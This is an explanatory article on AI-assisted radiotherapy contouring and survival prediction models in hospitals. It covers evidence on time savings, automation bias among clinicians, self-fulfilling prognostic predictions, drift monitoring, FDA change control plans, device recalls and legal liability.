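AI contouring does not necessarily let patients start treatment sooner. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) followed 626 treatment plans at eight NHS radiotherapy departments. Contouring the organs by hand took a median of three days, while the AI contours were ready the same day. But the median time from planning scan to first treatment was 17 days with AI and 15 without, and the difference was not statistically significant. Departments had booked their review sessions in advance, so finished contours were not reviewed until the next session. The comparison is rough because no department switched to AI during the study and some of the manual data came from earlier years.

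The first reviewer judged that 16 percent of the AI contour sets needed no edits, 64 percent minor edits, 16 percent moderate edits and 3.5 percent major edits. Head and neck and prostate cases needed the most work. Clinical oncologists reviewed all the manual contours but did the first review of only 38 percent of the AI ones. Dosimetrists, who plan radiation doses, and radiographers did most of the others. This frees scarce doctors, but it means that other staff are often the first to check the AI contours for errors.

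A model can also improve contours, especially for less practised users. *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 97 radiation oncologists in low- and middle-income countries to contour eight head and neck organs by hand or with AI. Without prior teaching, the AI group had higher Dice scores against an expert consensus, by 0.10 for the oral cavity and 0.07 for the parotid gland, and contoured the lower jaw 6.6 minutes faster.

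### Errors that survive review

Those results are averages. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the starting contour is wrong. The researchers gave 13 physicians in Essen flawed contours to correct. The patients had bladder cancer, and software had transferred each target from one scan to a later one in which the bladder had a different shape. Each physician corrected contours from three algorithms without knowing which was which. The researchers measured the remaining error in 13 small areas where two of the algorithms disagreed by more than 5 millimetres.

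The physicians did not fully correct the contours, so the algorithm they started from still affected the result. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the contour that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. On average, about 70 percent of the original error remained. The best physician left 43 percent and the worst removed none. Physicians with more than two years' experience did somewhat better than the rest. Combining the corrected contours into a consensus hardly helped, because the physicians had all started from the same inaccurate contour.

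The team chose areas with large errors at a single hospital, so 70 percent is not typical of routine work. The clinical target volume also has no sharp edge on a scan, which makes a suggested border harder to reject. The same is true of the target around the tongue tumour in the running example.

Better agreement between doctors can hide this effect. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists contoured 15 patients by hand and later edited AI contours of the same patients. The Dice score between the two oncologists' target contours rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with AI, but the edited contours of the target and rectum were generally no closer to a panel's consensus than the manual ones.

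Later reviewers may not catch what the first one missed. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) asked five physicists to check 20 automatically generated prostate plans, five of which contained planted user-entry mistakes, not contouring errors. The physicists caught 80 percent of the wrong prescriptions. Two missed every wrong safety margin around the target. The other three caught them all but also flagged between 37 and 87 percent of the correct margins as wrong. Labelling the margins "non-standard" in the plan made no difference. Court and colleagues recommend default margins and warnings at entry instead of relying on a later check.

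Temple and Rowbottom, however, suggest in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* that hospitals may soon be able to stop inspecting every contour if automated checks are accurate enough. They found extremely low rates of gross failure for healthy organs in the head and neck. Inspection does become tedious, and therefore unreliable, when failures are rare. But the argument applies to organs with a predictable shape, and tumours give an automated check little to compare against.

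### Automation bias in image reading

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a controlled experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade of suspicion for breast cancer. For each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

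| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong in most cases where the suggestion was wrong. The experiment exaggerates the danger in some respects, because few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong in 30 percent of cases, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The gap in accuracy between cases with correct and wrong suggestions also includes any help that the correct ones gave.

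*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared participants' diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). If those effects held elsewhere, an AI that was right more than about a quarter of the time would raise average accuracy, so automation bias alone is not a reason to reject a model. However, a clinician's review should not count as an independent check, because the AI's feedback can influence the clinician's diagnosis.

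*From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) recommends that clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's advice, where feasible. For the survival estimate, the team could write down its own guess before the 71 percent appears, which would take a few seconds. Drawing the contours first would cancel the time saved by using the model. A reasonable compromise is to list the suspicious nodes before opening the model's contour, because a missed node is more dangerous than a loose border.

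### Evidence of benefit to patients

Faster work and higher Dice scores do not show that patients live longer or suffer fewer side effects, and few manufacturers have tested whether they do. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that randomised trials support under 2 percent of cleared AI devices, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' count.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, provides much stronger evidence. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. With the software, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent fewer readings.

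Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, therefore concern interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and are often aggressive. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of these rates was 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out an increase of 20 percent or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but does not establish a reduction. The trial covered one national screening programme and did not measure deaths.

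A similar trial could test the contouring model by randomly assigning patients to manual or AI-assisted planning and following them for recurrence and side effects. The survival model is harder to test because it can only help by changing what doctors do.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

A survival estimate can change how long a patient lives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this affects the usual measures of accuracy.

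In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats only the patients who do not benefit. More patients with fast-growing tumours die, as the model predicted, which makes the model appear more accurate than before.

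In the mirror case, a model identifies patients at high risk of death and doctors give them an effective extra treatment. Many survive, so the predictions look wrong even though the model has helped to save lives. These illustrative figures cover both cases, with 100 patients in each risk group:

| | Harmful use | Helpful use |
|---|---|---|
| What doctors do | Stop treating the high-risk group | Give the high-risk group extra treatment |
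| Deaths in the low-risk group, before and after | 30 → 30 | 20 → 20 |
| Deaths in the high-risk group, before and after | 60 → 80 | 60 → 30 |
| AUC, before and after | 0.65 → 0.75 | 0.71 → 0.57 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the model that led to 20 more deaths and withdraw the one that prevented 30. The AUC can also rise when outcomes improve, as it would if doctors began giving a previously unused treatment to patients with a good outlook who benefited from it.

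A loss of calibration, meaning that predicted and observed deaths no longer match, shows that something has changed but not whether the change is good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes had no effect on the outcome, so a useful model should lose calibration.

This makes routine recalibration risky. In the harmful case, updating the model to the new 80 percent death rate would make withholding treatment look even more justified. In the helpful case, the updated model would predict a 30 percent death rate for the high-risk group, and doctors might stop the treatment that had lowered the risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a further problem, using the example of ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. If doctors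 withhold ECMO from stem-cell transplant patients because of a model's predictions, they can miss improvements in how well it works for those patients.

A cluster randomised trial can distinguish the two cases. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get access to the model, then compare the outcomes of all patients in the two groups. They randomise doctors instead of patients because a doctor who has seen the model's estimates may treat later patients differently, even without an estimate for them.

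Such trials are large. To detect a fall in two-year deaths from 20 to 15 percent with 80 percent power, an ordinary trial needs about 1,800 patients. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per hospital and $\rho$ measures how alike they are. With 100 patients per hospital and $\rho$ at 0.02, the factor is about 3, which means some 5,400 patients at 54 hospitals. Few suppliers of a survival model would pay for that.

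A hospital could compare outcomes before and after it introduced the model, but new drugs or other changes in care could explain any difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also give a table for working out from a model's AUC whether its past use did harm, but they do not recommend it for evaluating new models. The table applies only under strict conditions, including that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Predictions in a silent trial cannot influence treatment, so data from the trial are the best baseline for later comparisons.

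A better remedy is a model that predicts survival under each treatment, so that the man with the tongue tumour gets one estimate for surgery and another for radiotherapy. Building such a model requires data from large randomised trials, or records that include every important reason why doctors chose one treatment over another.

### Monitoring a model in use

Even if doctors ignored its output, a model's accuracy could change. Scanners, treatments and patients all change over time, and the resulting change in a model's inputs or accuracy is known as drift. The hospital can look for it in several ways:

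| Check | Example | How soon it can warn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scanner software version, voxel size, missing clinical stage | Same day | Does not show whether accuracy has changed |
| Outputs | Median tumour volume, nodes per patient, scans with no tumour found | Months or years | Patients vary widely |
| Sampled re-contouring | An oncologist contours five random patients a month without seeing the model's output | Months | Too few cases to find rare failures |
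| Calibration | Predicted and observed two-year survival | Years | Treatment may have changed the outcome |

Awais and Rehman suggest sampling cases in which the radiologist disagreed with the model, along with overrides and known safety incidents, because staff don't have time to recheck every case. This finds more errors per hour of work than random sampling, but it misses errors that the clinician accepted, which the Essen experiment suggests could be common. The hospital needs to sample some random cases as well to find these.

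Software can automatically record how much doctors edit a model's contours, but a fall in editing can mean either better contours or less careful reviewers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, compared a model's contours of healthy organs with the final contours that doctors approved for rectal cancer treatment. The average Dice score was 0.80 when doctors drew by hand without seeing the model's output, and 0.88 when they edited it. The model was the same in both cases, so the score rose because the doctors' contours had moved closer to the model's.

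### A scanner upgrade

Suppose the hospital in the running example installs new PET reconstruction software, which turns the scanner's raw measurements into images. The images are sharper, so the model draws tighter borders, and the median tumour volume falls from 16 to 13 millilitres. The contours still look right, but the illustrative Cox model used earlier would raise the man's estimated chance of surviving two years from 71 to about 73 percent, even though his tumour is the same.

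An input check would flag the new software version on the first scan. For the output check to detect the fall reliably, the hospital would need roughly 360 patients before the upgrade and 360 after it, assuming about two thirds of tumours measure between 6 and 43 millilitres. At 150 patients a year, the second group would take almost two and a half years to collect.

Processing the same patients' raw data with both the old and the new software, then running the model on both sets of images, would be much quicker because differences between patients would no longer matter. If the two volumes for one patient typically differ by about 20 percent for random reasons, around ten patients are enough. This method requires the hospital to have kept the raw data. It doesn't work for a new scanner, because few patients can have two scans, so the hospital would have to repeat part of its audit.

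The hospital should decide in advance how to respond to each warning. Saini and colleagues call for written rules on when to issue an alert, stop using a model, return to an earlier version, recalibrate or revalidate. After an unannounced software change, for example, the hospital could keep using the contours with full review but stop passing volumes to the survival model until it had compared results from before and after the change.

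### Why survival models get their answer late

If the upgrade takes place on 1 March 2027, the first patient scanned afterwards will have a known two-year outcome in March 2029, and a full year's group of 150 patients will have theirs in March 2030. If 20 percent are expected to die, the margin of error for the observed death rate is about six percentage points, so even after three years the hospital could detect only a large error.

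Deaths within six months can give an earlier warning if the model predicts a whole survival curve. But if only 5 percent of patients die that soon, a year's group of about 150 patients will include only seven or eight such deaths. Early deaths are also of little use for detecting the effect of a new treatment that prevents late relapses. Input checks are more important for a survival model than for a contouring model because they may be the only timely warning.

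### Assess-AI and the FDA's request for comment

A single hospital has few cases and no outside results to compare with its own. Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, collects data on imaging AI in clinical use. According to Saini and colleagues, it supports monitoring, comparison between hospitals and review of cases in which the AI and the radiologist disagreed. Such comparisons can help locate a fault, since a rise in disagreements at one hospital probably has a local cause, such as a scanner, while a rise at every hospital in the week of an update is probably due to the software.

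Like any method based on disagreement, the registry cannot detect a wrong suggestion that the radiologist accepts. A hospital would also still have to organise its own follow-up for a survival model, because a radiologist's report cannot confirm survival estimates.

Regulators have not settled how to monitor devices. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledges that manufacturers often evaluate AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which do not predict how the devices will behave as clinical conditions change. The agency asked for practical experience with performance measures, evaluation methods, data sources, triggers for closer checks, how people use the devices, and other good practices. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The document is not guidance and proposes no new duties.

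None of its questions is directly about how to tell whether a model has made treatment worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly criticize earlier FDA principles, which they say focus on predictive performance. They want regulators to prioritize changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes.

### Planned updates

When monitoring reveals a fault, the manufacturer may need to retrain the model. A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which discourages frequent improvements. To avoid this, the manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, included in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

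FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts, shown here with invented examples for the contouring model. FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

| Part | What it must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each specific change, how often it may happen, and whether it applies everywhere or only at certain sites | Retrain once a year with PET/CT scans from two more scanner makers |
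| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release the change, with pass marks | Test on 300 new patients; release only if the model finds at least as many nodes on every scanner type |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and how to reduce the risks | Better results on new scanners might come with worse results on old ones |

The FDA recommends that a predetermined change control plan cover a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. If an update doesn't meet the plan's pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. A new purpose, such as measuring tumour volume to predict survival, would probably need a new submission to the FDA.

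Plans can include changes for individual sites. A supplier could use such a plan to offer local recalibration of a survival model as part of the authorised product, so that the hospital would not take on the manufacturer's duties.

The FDA also recommends that a device's labelling state that the device has a plan for changes, describe the changes made under that plan, and give current performance. Public summaries should outline the planned changes and tests. A hospital can therefore learn before buying a product that the version it audits may not be the one it uses a year later.

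### What an update means for the hospital

The local audit applies to the old version, although an update may well be better. Wang and colleagues report that a Beijing hospital replaced its own contouring model for rectal cancer in December 2024, after more than six years. In a test with six oncologists and 21 patients, the new version reduced contouring time by 22 percent compared with the old one. Two senior oncologists also rated the unedited contours without knowing which version had drawn them, and gave the new version an average of 4.02 out of 5 and the old one 3.26. The hospital had trained both versions on its own patients, so a supplier's update might bring a smaller improvement.

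A higher average can also hide new errors. Suppose the old version finds 90 of 100 lymph nodes and the new one finds 93. The new version may find eight of the ten nodes that the old one missed, but miss five that the old one found. Oncologists who have learned where the old version fails will not be looking for these new errors.

The hospital can check for this by keeping the scans and reference contours from its audit and running both versions on the scans. Experts then need to examine only the cases where the versions differ. The supplier must not train on these scans, because that would invalidate the test.

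The survival model also needs a new check, even though it has not changed. If the updated contouring model measures volumes 10 percent larger, the man's prediction falls from 71 percent to 70. If the updated model starts including lymph nodes in the tumour volume and the total doubles, the prediction falls to 64 percent. The supplier of the contouring model may not know that the hospital uses the volume to predict survival, so its tests might not cover this effect.

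The contract with the supplier should require notice of each update and let the hospital postpone it, test it and return to the previous version. A security fix may be too urgent to postpone, but the supplier can usually release it separately from a retrained network.

### Recalls and incident reports

Some faults are discovered only after patients have been affected. Lin and colleagues also searched for later problems with the 691 AI devices in their audit. They found 489 adverse-event reports involving 36 of the devices. The reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices a total of 113 times, mostly because of software problems.

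*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that 60 of 950 devices were recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before sale missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use. In the United States, a recall can be a software correction, so hospitals do not always have to stop using the product.

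Nobody can calculate a device's failure rate from the number of reports about it, because nobody publishes how many patients it has been used on. A popular product may have more reports only because more hospitals use it. A report also doesn't prove that the device caused the harm. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 might relate to the AI, while 148 contained too little information to tell.

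Under-reporting is probably the larger problem, so a small number of reports is weak evidence of safety. American hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but not malfunctions. If the contouring model misses a node and the oncologist approves the contour, staff may record the relapse as a clinical error or as bad luck. A survival model could overestimate every patient's chances by ten percentage points without causing an identifiable incident. If the FDA does not enforce the device rules against that model, its supplier may not be filing reports.

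### Who answers for harm

In a hypothetical case, a contouring model misses a cancerous node in a man's neck, and the cancer returns in the untreated node. The supplier knew that sharper PET images could cause this error but did not mention it in the instructions. The hospital had upgraded its scanner without retesting the model. The oncologist approved the contour in two minutes.

The oncologist, the hospital and the supplier could each be liable, on different grounds. A court would ask whether the oncologist took as much care as a competent colleague would have, and a software error is unlikely to be a complete defence. The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs and may also be at fault for skipping the test. The supplier may be liable for a defective product or for failing to warn users.

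In the US, patients can usually sue the manufacturers of AI devices under state law, because nearly all of these devices have reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The Supreme Court has held that this clearance generally does not block such claims, whereas premarket approval blocks most of them.

A new EU product liability directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that their updates introduce. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also be liable as a manufacturer. This could include a hospital that retrains a model. Courts may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove one.

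Saini and colleagues argue that the power to override a recommendation is not an adequate safeguard by itself, and they want hospitals to assign responsibilities for each stage of a model's use. Suppliers often argue that the clinician makes the final decision, but the Essen experiment supports Saini and colleagues. Trained physicians who were trying to correct a contour left most of the error in place, so a supplier can foresee that some of its model's errors will reach patients. It would be unfair to hold only the last person to look at the scan responsible, but an oncologist who approves contours without looking at them has not done the check expected under the instructions.

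A court can divide responsibility fairly only if it knows what each party did. The hospital should keep the model's original contour as well as the edited one, the software versions of the model and scanner, and the name of the person who approved the result. If it stores only the final contour, nobody can later tell whether the model missed a lymph node or the oncologist removed it from the contour.

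Claims about a wrong survival estimate would be harder to win. The patient would have to show that a correct estimate would have led to different treatment, and that this treatment would probably have worked. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English case, a delayed cancer diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 percent. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Some American states do allow patients to claim for a lost chance of survival.
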